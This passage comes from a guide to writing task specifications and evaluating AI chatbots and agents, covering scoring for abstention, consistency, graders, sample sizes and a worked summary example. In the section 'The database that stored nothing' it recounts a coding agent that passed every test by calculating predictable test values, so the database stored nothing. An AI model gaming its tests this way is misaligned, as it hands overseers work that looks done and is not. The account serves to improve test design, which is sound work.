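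If people still disagree about the threshold, someone has to choose one. *Statement 12* requires agencies to document the trade-offs and make sure stakeholders understand them. Recording who wanted which threshold, and why the decision-maker chose a different one, also makes it easier to revisit the choice when the consequences of errors change.

### When no answer is better than a wrong one

A system that can respond "I don't know" has a third possible result besides a right or wrong answer. If officers ask the chatbot whether a trial ran during the school holidays, a wrong answer could do more harm than no answer.

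Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual scoring discourages models from answering "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. They think this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently, since developers tune models to do well on such tests.

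Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions. The evaluator tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. This penalty is the same as the exchange rate in the net benefit formula, with wrong answers in place of false alarms.

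Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions. One always answers, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The other gets 72 right and 3 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the remaining 25.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Chatbot that always answers | Chatbot that sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 69 |
| 75% | 3 | 20 | 63 |
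| 90% | 9 | −100 | 45 |

The table uses the same answers at every target, but a good model would abstain more often as the stated target rose. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for this by giving a model the same questions with different targets and comparing how often it is right and wrong at each.

One objection is that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a wrong answer, which varies between uses and users, so the makers of a general benchmark can only choose a somewhat arbitrary target. This is less of a problem for somebody who has written a task specification and can estimate that harm.

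Another difficulty is that answers aren't simply right, wrong or missing. Giving the wrong month for a trial is less serious than inventing a trial. A model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. If one claim in a twenty-claim summary is false, the simplest version of the rule counts the whole summary as wrong. An evaluator would do better to score each claim and give serious errors more weight.

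Abstaining can also have drawbacks. If a right answer saves an officer 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, the target should be 90 ÷ (10 + 90), or 90%. But if she also loses 5 minutes whenever the chatbot declines to answer, the target falls to (90 − 5) ÷ 100, or 85%. The target could be far lower in an emergency, where waiting is dangerous.

Alternatively, the model can output its confidence as a number, and each user can choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 80% confidence, the penalty is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's real chance of being right, so overstating confidence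 does not increase the expected reward.

Stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A chatbot that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an officer can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. They found that the ability to separate successes from failures had improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, where some of the newest models were worse. A specification that depends on a confidence threshold should therefore include a criterion for this ability as well as for calibration.

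### Average and consistent success

Some jobs require many successes in a row. If the tries are independent, a system that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

The attempts may not be independent, though. A system that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks would succeed in all eight attempts at each of the other 90%. Researchers therefore run each task repeatedly and report pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed.

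*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to every model six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers.

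| Model | Right on a single try | At least one right answer in 16 | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 when all 16 answers must be right. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 right much more often than the roughly 70% expected if its errors were scattered at random, because it fails the same few questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

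About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. An organisation that wants a model to read charts shouldn't expect more computing time to make its answers consistent.

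The exam also shows how a small change in the success criterion can affect a score. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because a model has no good reason to refuse such harmless questions. Under this rule, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%. It refused in 1.6% of its attempts, and counting both refusals and the few answers cut off by a length limit as correct would have raised its score to 67.4%.

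The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. There is also no human baseline for consistency. Individuals working without a calculator answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each tried a question only once and nobody tried the variants. The researchers had also removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve, which raised the human score.

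Agents that carry out longer tasks also often fail on one run at a task they solve on another. The Princeton tests described earlier covered models up to late 2025, and Rabanser and colleagues have since added some from mid-2026. The newer models were not reliably more consistent than older ones on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents also did worse when somebody rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. However, the benchmarks had only 165 and 26 tasks, and the same models might give different results with other software around them.

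Their measure of consistency is (2*s* − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where *s* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five of five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task on which the agent always fails also scores 1, so a criterion for consistency is useful only alongside one for success.

How much consistency to require depends on who sees the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. An officer who dislikes a summary can ask for another, but software that automatically publishes the first summary overnight can't, so the department should require more consistency for that use. For some work, such as suggesting headlines, officers may prefer different results each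 time.

### How the choice of outcome decides the verdict

Even a well-written criterion can measure the wrong stage of the work. Two studies of programmers from 2026 show how much this matters.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, because many of those who seemed not to be using AI at the time may have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. (The figure for releases leaves out the agents that work alone, which can't issue releases themselves.)

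| Outcome | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A manager would report a rise of 180% by counting commits but 30% by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues think the gain is smaller for releases because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release, and these steps have not sped up as much. They also found that more new apps were appearing in four large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. Either the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

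The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some of the effect may come from a burst of enthusiasm for coding. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by about 23%, much less than the AI agents did. The study largely omits software that companies write for their own use, where an improvement might never appear as a public release.

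He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied such a setting, using data on 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. In April 2026 the number was close to double. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the number of fixes after merging. Pull requests also became larger, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

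This was a success by the company's criterion, but the criterion left out the reviewers. Each of them now handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews came to cover more changes than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The steady rate of reversals is reassuring only if somebody would still notice a bad change. He and colleagues also warn that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity, and that without random assignment they can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Their strictest comparison of developers with their own earlier output suggests an increase to about 1.5 times the earlier level, rather than double.

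The two studies are compatible, since one company can double its pull requests while the number of finished products across the industry rises much less. An evaluator should choose the outcome closest to what the decision-maker wants, and add a criterion for whichever stage has to handle the extra output. If the chatbot lets the transport department publish 100 summaries a month instead of 50, the colleague who spends 20 minutes checking each one will need almost 17 more hours a month. Without that time, she will have to check each summary in half the time, and the catch rate that the head of communications measured may no longer apply.

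## Building tests and graders that match the specification

An evaluator can check some requirements in a specification from the outputs alone, but others need a controlled study with users, and a few can be checked only in the field. For example, no test of the summaries alone would reveal that a hurried colleague had begun to miss errors. To sort the requirements, the evaluator can ask whether two identical outputs could deserve different verdicts depending on what people do with them. If not, graders need only the outputs and their sources. If so, a controlled study is enough when people react to the output straight away. Habits, workloads and unplanned uses take weeks to develop, so somebody has to look for them in the field.

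| Line of the specification | Where to test it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No claim stronger than the report's | Outputs | Graders compare each summary with its report |
| No names of injured people | Outputs | A program searches every summary for names from the appendix |
| Councillors understand what a trial showed | Controlled study | A random half read the summary and the rest the press release, and all answer the same questions |
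| The checker catches most overstatements | Controlled study | The evaluator plants known errors |
| Officers save ten minutes per summary | Field | Officers record their time before and after the launch |
| Councillors don't vote on the summary alone | Field | Somebody reads the briefing notes from the first three months |

It makes sense to test the outputs first because that costs the least. If graders reject 40 summaries in 100, the department needn't recruit any councillors. If the outputs are good, it still needs the study with councillors. In the medical-advice experiment, the models did far better alone than the people who used them.

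Testing an agent with simulated users can give a misleading estimate of how well it would perform with real ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that compared simulated users with real people from four countries on customer-service tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Success rates with simulated customers were also too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so an evaluator can't correct them by subtracting a constant.

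A field test needs a baseline too. The department could give half its officers the chatbot in March and the other half in June, then compare the two groups during the months between. Otherwise, it might credit the chatbot with saving time when the spring was just quiet.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST tried combining several kinds of test in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report on the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a diet, and planning a trip.

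NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) gives each level of testing its own purpose. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its maker claims, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it. In the meal-planning scenario, model testers sent the application a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make it recommend forbidden ingredients or withhold harmless recipes. Field testers used it to plan a meal that suited their own diets, chatting for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

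Annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations. NIST converted the labels and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined them in what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. Individual answers are the leaves, and each branch summarises the values below it, usually by averaging. The overall score is the worst of the three levels' scores. The results for three of the applications were as follows.

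| | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the worst level) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application doing a different task. Within a column, though, results can differ between levels. The trip planner showed almost no problems on the fixed prompts, but people then found some. The meal planner had its worst results on the fixed prompts and its best with field testers.

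Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the application handled scripted prompts badly, or the prompts didn't resemble real use. The first seems to explain only part of the difference. Field testers rated their own conversations 2.03, and annotators rated the same conversations 3.56, which is still far better than the 6.30 for the scripted ones.

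The overall score also depends heavily on how NIST combined the three levels. NIST took the worst one, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, where Greenberg and colleagues note that the samples were small. Averaging the levels would have given 4.16. Taking the worst level suits a cautious buyer, but she should choose that rule before she sees the scores.

The pilot has other limits. NIST decided which questions counted towards which quality only after the testing, but plans to do this at the design stage in future. The published trees draw on only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and don't account for uncertainty. The field tests were closer to a laboratory study, because people were following instructions to "suppose" that they wanted to plan a meal. The tests didn't show whether anyone would cook from a bad recipe, although the questionnaire included a question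 about how likely that was.

### Which cases to test, and how many

Test items should come from the workflow the specification describes. The department can list every report from last year, including those its chatbot failed to open, and draw from the list at random. It should draw the officers' prompts from the logs the same way.

If a fifth of the reports are scans, a random sample of 200 will include about 40. The department could test 100 scans and 100 clean files to learn more about scans, but it must then weight the results by each type's share of the reports. With the earlier example's pass rates of 70% on scans and 95% on clean files, the unweighted average is 82.5%, but the rate in ordinary use is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%.

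The number of items needed depends on the limit in the specification. If a test for rare failures finds none in *n* cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

The rule estimates the highest failure rate *p* at which *n* independent trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues limit the rule to more than 30 cases because the approximation gets worse for small samples.

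To show that fewer than 1% of summaries name an injured person, the department therefore needs 300 summaries with no failures. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test can allow a few failures and give a good system a better chance.

| Failures allowed | Summaries needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
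|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 1 | 475 | 31% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% |

The department must pick a row before it starts. If it plans for 300, finds a failure and extends the test to 475, it gives a bad system a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The trials must also be independent. Ten summaries of each of 30 reports do not count as 300 independent trials, because a chatbot that fails on a report once will probably fail on it again. Finding no failures overall is also weaker evidence about each group of reports. If 60 of the 300 reports were scans, the failure rate on scans could still be 5%.

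### Work that passes the tests and fails the task

A large, well-chosen sample won't help if the grader checks the wrong thing. Programming provides the clearest evidence, because automatic tests can grade code and a project's maintainers can then say whether they would accept it.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with manual review in a small study. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

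Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks. The sample is very small, both projects have high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

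METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with some of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software where a change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests.

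The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted in the past, and they approved only 68% of them. Human reviewers are inconsistent, and without this baseline METR would have blamed the AI for all the rejections. It therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers as graders. (With only 47 changes behind it, the 68% could really be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.)

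Some changes were rejected for style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the fault. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and better instructions might have helped. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller for current models, but a test score still can't show how large it is.

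### The database that stored nothing

The agents in METR's studies couldn't see the tests, but an agent that gets repeated feedback from a test can find ways to pass that nobody intended. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an example from a talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the database about six times faster and every test passed, but the database no longer stored anything. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program calculated each requested value instead of retrieving it.

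*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stoica's group, identifies two separate faults here. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that a database must keep the values its users give it, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought to. The model gap is the difference between the operating conditions a test assumes (the "model") and the real ones. Real users, for example, store values that no program could predict.

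The researchers needed to fix both the specification and the test. If they had added the storage requirement but kept the predictable values, the test still couldn't have distinguished stored values from calculated ones. Unpredictable values alone would have stopped the agent from calculating them, but without a written requirement it might have found another shortcut, such as keeping values only until the computer restarts.

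Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, where a grader fails to enforce a written requirement. Each gap needs a different repair, so it helps to know which one caused a failure.

| Gap | Example for the department | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No criterion mentions the engineers' caveats | Add one |
| Model | The test uses clean files, but officers paste in scans | Sample from the real workflow |
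| Evaluation | The rules forbid unsupported causal claims, but the grader passes "cuts waiting times" | Correct or replace the grader |

In principle, a mathematical proof can close the evaluation gap for a piece of software. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed in a changing world, except for narrow properties such as whether a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly. Extra reviewers don't help much if they all work from the same incomplete specification. The researchers suggest asking people to look for solutions that meet every written requirement but defeat the specification's purpose. For the department, one such solution would be a summary that copies the engineers' most technical paragraph word for word. It would overstate nothing and include every caveat, but no councillor could follow it.

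### Engineering without a research result

Sometimes the part of a job that a program can check is also the part that AI does best. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided automatic scoring for this reason. They used the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

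The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents would have earned nearly full marks on a checklist of engineering steps.

The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent then concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

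Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models are now available. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and logs so that other experts can disagree. Still, a laboratory that wants publishable research should treat the engineering as a separate criterion and have experts judge the rest.

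### Tests that reject good work

Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark the company had earlier recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation.

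Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed working code, while others passed incomplete work. Some instructions left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The best model's score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them.

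These faults don't simply cancel out. An overly strict test favours a model that happens to guess the expected details or was trained on the original solution. How often this problem occurs also varies between benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, METR's maintainers looked at 27 tasks where AI code had failed the tests and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

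Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. On one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, perhaps because refusing was often the right response.

An evaluator can catch many such faults by testing the grader before using it to test the system. The department could ask three officers to write their own acceptable summaries of the same report and confirm that the grader passes all three. It should then submit a blank page, a summary of the wrong report, and a summary of the right report with a planted overstatement, and confirm that the grader fails them all.

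### Checking a model used as a grader

A language model can grade thousands of summaries overnight, but someone must first check its grades against those of experts. The experts should grade a sample of the summaries the model will be used on, without seeing its grades.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judge one another's feedback. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Suppose the department's grader accepts 96% of good summaries and rejects 25% of bad ones, and 100 of 1,000 summaries are bad. It would judge 889 of the 1,000 summaries correctly, an overall agreement of about 89%, but would accept 75 of the 100 bad ones.

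| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass (900) | 864 | 36 |
| Experts fail (100) | 75 | 25 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 889 summaries, or 88.9%, which looks good until one notices that a grader that passed everything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The experts pass 90% of the summaries and the grader passes 93.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 84.5% and both would fail 0.6%, so they would agree on 85.1% by chance. They actually agree on 88.9%, so kappa is (0.889 − 0.851) ÷ (1 − 0.851), or about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

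Kappa isn't enough either, because it changes with the mix of cases. If only 1% of the summaries were bad and the grader made errors at the same rates, kappa would fall to 0.08. The evaluator should also report how often the grader fails good work and how often it passes bad work. She can then use both rates to correct the grader's score. The grader passes 96% of good summaries and 75% of bad ones, and its measured pass rate is 93.9%, so the true pass rate is (93.9% − 75%) ÷ (96% − 75%), or 90%. But with a grader this lenient, an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate shifts the corrected figure by almost five points, so it would be better to find another grader.

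Measuring what share of bad outputs a grader catches requires many bad outputs. A random sample of 100 summaries would contain about ten bad ones. If the grader caught eight of those, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 50 bad summaries and 40 caught, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. The experts may therefore need to label extra summaries that are likely to be bad. Kirgis and colleagues lacked good papers instead. Their agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers deserved rejection, so nobody can tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

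According to Caban, Cohen's kappa suits two graders who both sort every item into categories, and Fleiss' kappa suits three or more graders. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing verdicts and scales such as 1 to 5. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the score decides whether to deploy a system. These thresholds are one researcher's proposals, although the lowest follows Krippendorff. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He picked the papers to cover different kinds of practice, so that proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field.

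Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can agree with them. NIST (2025) reports that in the ARIA pilot, annotators' uncalibrated labels were inconclusive 35% of the time on whether an application had broken its rules. The department should have two experts label the same summaries and discuss their differences before it treats a grader's disagreement with one of them as an error by the grader.

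*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 45 questions for anyone using a model as a grader. The first questions cover the domain, the audience and the known risks. Later ones cover whether the test set included hard cases, which instructions the evaluator tried, when she stopped adjusting them, and what harm a wrong verdict could do. The paper combines earlier advice into the checklist and relies on that literature to justify it.

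### Criteria that change during grading

Another item on the checklist is whether the evaluator changed her criteria after adjusting the grader. This relates to a serious objection to writing a specification first, which is that people may not know what they want until they see some outputs.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people build graders. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion while the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool keeps the checks that best match those marks, and reports the share of bad outputs they catch and the share of good outputs they wrongly fail.

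Nine professionals who work with language models tried the tool on a task adapted from a real product. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but changed those criteria as they graded, and some altered earlier grades. This happened even to people who had graded some outputs before writing any criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before people have judged outputs.

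A study of nine people can show that criteria drift happens, but not how often. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found it again among both subject experts and ordinary users, who expanded their criteria after seeing outputs. It also raises the question of whether the changes were improvements or just reactions to the particular outputs people saw. For example, if the chatbot's summaries are all smooth and vague, a grader may start to reward smoothness, or may focus so much on vagueness that they overlook wrong numbers.

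The objection shows that the department can't write perfect criteria without trying them out, but it can still do that and settle the criteria before the final measurement. The process has four steps.

1. It writes a first version of the criteria from the intended use and the workflow, and dates it.
2. Graders apply it to a pilot set of perhaps 40 summaries, preferably from more than one chatbot so that they don't fit the criteria to one system's habits. They may revise the criteria as often as they like, recording each change and the reason for it.
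3. They regrade the whole pilot set with the last version, since their early grades followed different rules. The head of communications then approves and dates that version.
4. Graders apply it, unchanged, to a fresh random sample that nobody used in the pilot. Only this sample counts towards the final score, so if the limit calls for 300 clean summaries, all 300 must be new.

Suppose the pilot graders find a summary that reports the average fall in waiting times but omits the two junctions that got slower. They add a rule that summaries must mention results that go against the main finding. This revision is sound because councillors near those junctions would want to know about them. A revision that allowed the phrase "cuts waiting times" because the favoured chatbot often writes it would be suspect.

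The fresh sample may still reveal a fault nobody foresaw. The department should then report the score under the approved version, describe the fault and count it separately. If the fault is serious enough, the head of communications can refuse to publish the summaries whatever the score. But if she wants a score under a revised version, she will need another fresh sample.

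## Worked example: summarising a report without overstating the evidence

Suppose the engineers' report on the traffic-light trial goes to the city's finance director. She will read only the chatbot's summary before deciding whether to spend £1.8 million on a three-year contract for the software at 100 more junctions. The table compares a full specification for that summary with the request an officer would normally type.

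| | "Summarise the report" | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Produce a summary | Tell the finance director what the trial showed, so that she can fund 100 junctions, fund a second trial or refuse both |
| Workflow | Not stated | An officer gives the chatbot the whole report, including tables and appendices, and forwards the summary unedited |
| Reliance | Not stated | The director has no training in traffic engineering, won't see the report and can't leave the contract early |
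| Success criteria | Not stated | No claim stronger than the evidence; every finding that could change her decision; none of those findings weaker than the evidence; then as many other findings as fit into 100 words |
| Measurement | Not stated | Two graders who have read the report check every claim, and at most 2 summaries in 100 may fail |
| Baseline | Not stated | Officers' own summaries of the same reports |

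The limit is stricter than the 5 in 100 that the department might accept on its website, because the director can't undo a signed contract.

The report has ten key findings.

1. Average waiting times fell by 12% across the eight junctions in three months.
2. Two of the eight junctions got slower.
3. The trial ran through the school holidays.
4. Without comparison junctions, the engineers can't tell whether the software caused the fall.
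5. Buses waited 15% less at the three junctions on bus routes.
6. Pedestrians waited an average of four seconds longer to cross.
7. The software failed twice, and the lights went back to fixed timings.
8. The software costs £6,000 per junction per year.
9. Of the 60 drivers who answered a survey, 38 thought that traffic flowed better.
10. The engineers want a second trial in term time.

Two chatbots summarise it. Summary A reads:

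> New traffic-light software cuts waiting times by 12% and speeds up buses by 15%. Drivers say traffic flows better. During the three-month trial, which ran through the school holidays, two of the eight junctions got slower and pedestrians waited four seconds longer to cross. The software failed twice, and the lights went back to fixed timings. It costs £6,000 per junction per year. The engineers want a second trial in term time.

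Summary B reads:

> In a three-month trial of new traffic-light software, average waiting times fell by 12% across eight junctions, although waits got longer at two of them. The trial ran through the school holidays and had no comparison junctions, so the engineers can't tell whether the software caused the fall. Pedestrians waited four seconds longer to cross. The software costs £6,000 per junction per year. The engineers want a second trial in term time.

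Summary A covers every finding except the fourth, but it overstates three of them. "Cuts" is a causal claim. "Speeds up buses by 15%" confuses waiting time with journey time. If a bus spends a tenth of its journey waiting at traffic lights, 15% less waiting would shorten the journey by only 1.5%. "Drivers say" presents 38 survey answers as the opinion of drivers in general. Summary B overstates nothing, but it leaves out the buses, the failures and the survey.

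| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Key findings covered | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claims stronger than the evidence | 3 | 0 |
| Required findings covered (1–4, 6, 8 and 10) | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Result for "summarise the report" | First | Second |
| Result for the full specification | Fails | Passes |

A grader who saw only the bare request would probably count findings and prefer A. Under the full specification, A fails no matter how many findings it includes. The ranking doesn't depend much on having a pass-or-fail rule. If each finding added one point and each overstatement subtracted a fraction of a point, B would score higher if that fraction exceeded two thirds.

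The list of required findings matters more. If the director wants to know about any software failure, the seventh finding becomes required and B fails too. She should therefore choose the required findings herself, before seeing either summary.

### Faithful to the report, or to its evidence

The engineers in this example were careful. Suppose they had instead written on the first page that the software cut waiting times by 12%, and mentioned the lack of comparison junctions only in an appendix. A "faithful" summary could then mean two different things.

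| The report's main claim | The summary | Faithful to what the report says | Faithful to what its evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits fell by 12%, cause unknown | The software cut waits by 12% | No | No |
| The software cut waits by 12% | The software cut waits by 12% | Yes | No |
| The software cut waits by 12% | Waits fell by 12%, cause unknown | No | Yes |

A grader can check a summary against the report by comparing two texts, but checking it against the evidence is harder because it requires someone who can judge how the engineers ran the trial. A journalist who wants to know what the engineers claimed needs a summary that is faithful to the report, while the finance director needs one that is faithful to the evidence. A summary can be both if it attributes the claim and adds the limitation: "The engineers say that the software cut waits by 12%, but they had no comparison junctions."

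Exaggerated reports aren't rare, and the exaggeration is often in the part that a hurried reader or a chatbot sees first. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model scored how strongly each article's abstract, discussion and conclusions stated the main result, from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious on average. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the three sections were about equally confident. The ratings come from one model and the journals from one publisher. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human judgments because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text. Still, a chatbot that has only the abstract could repeat it exactly and state the result more confidently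 than the researchers did in their discussion.

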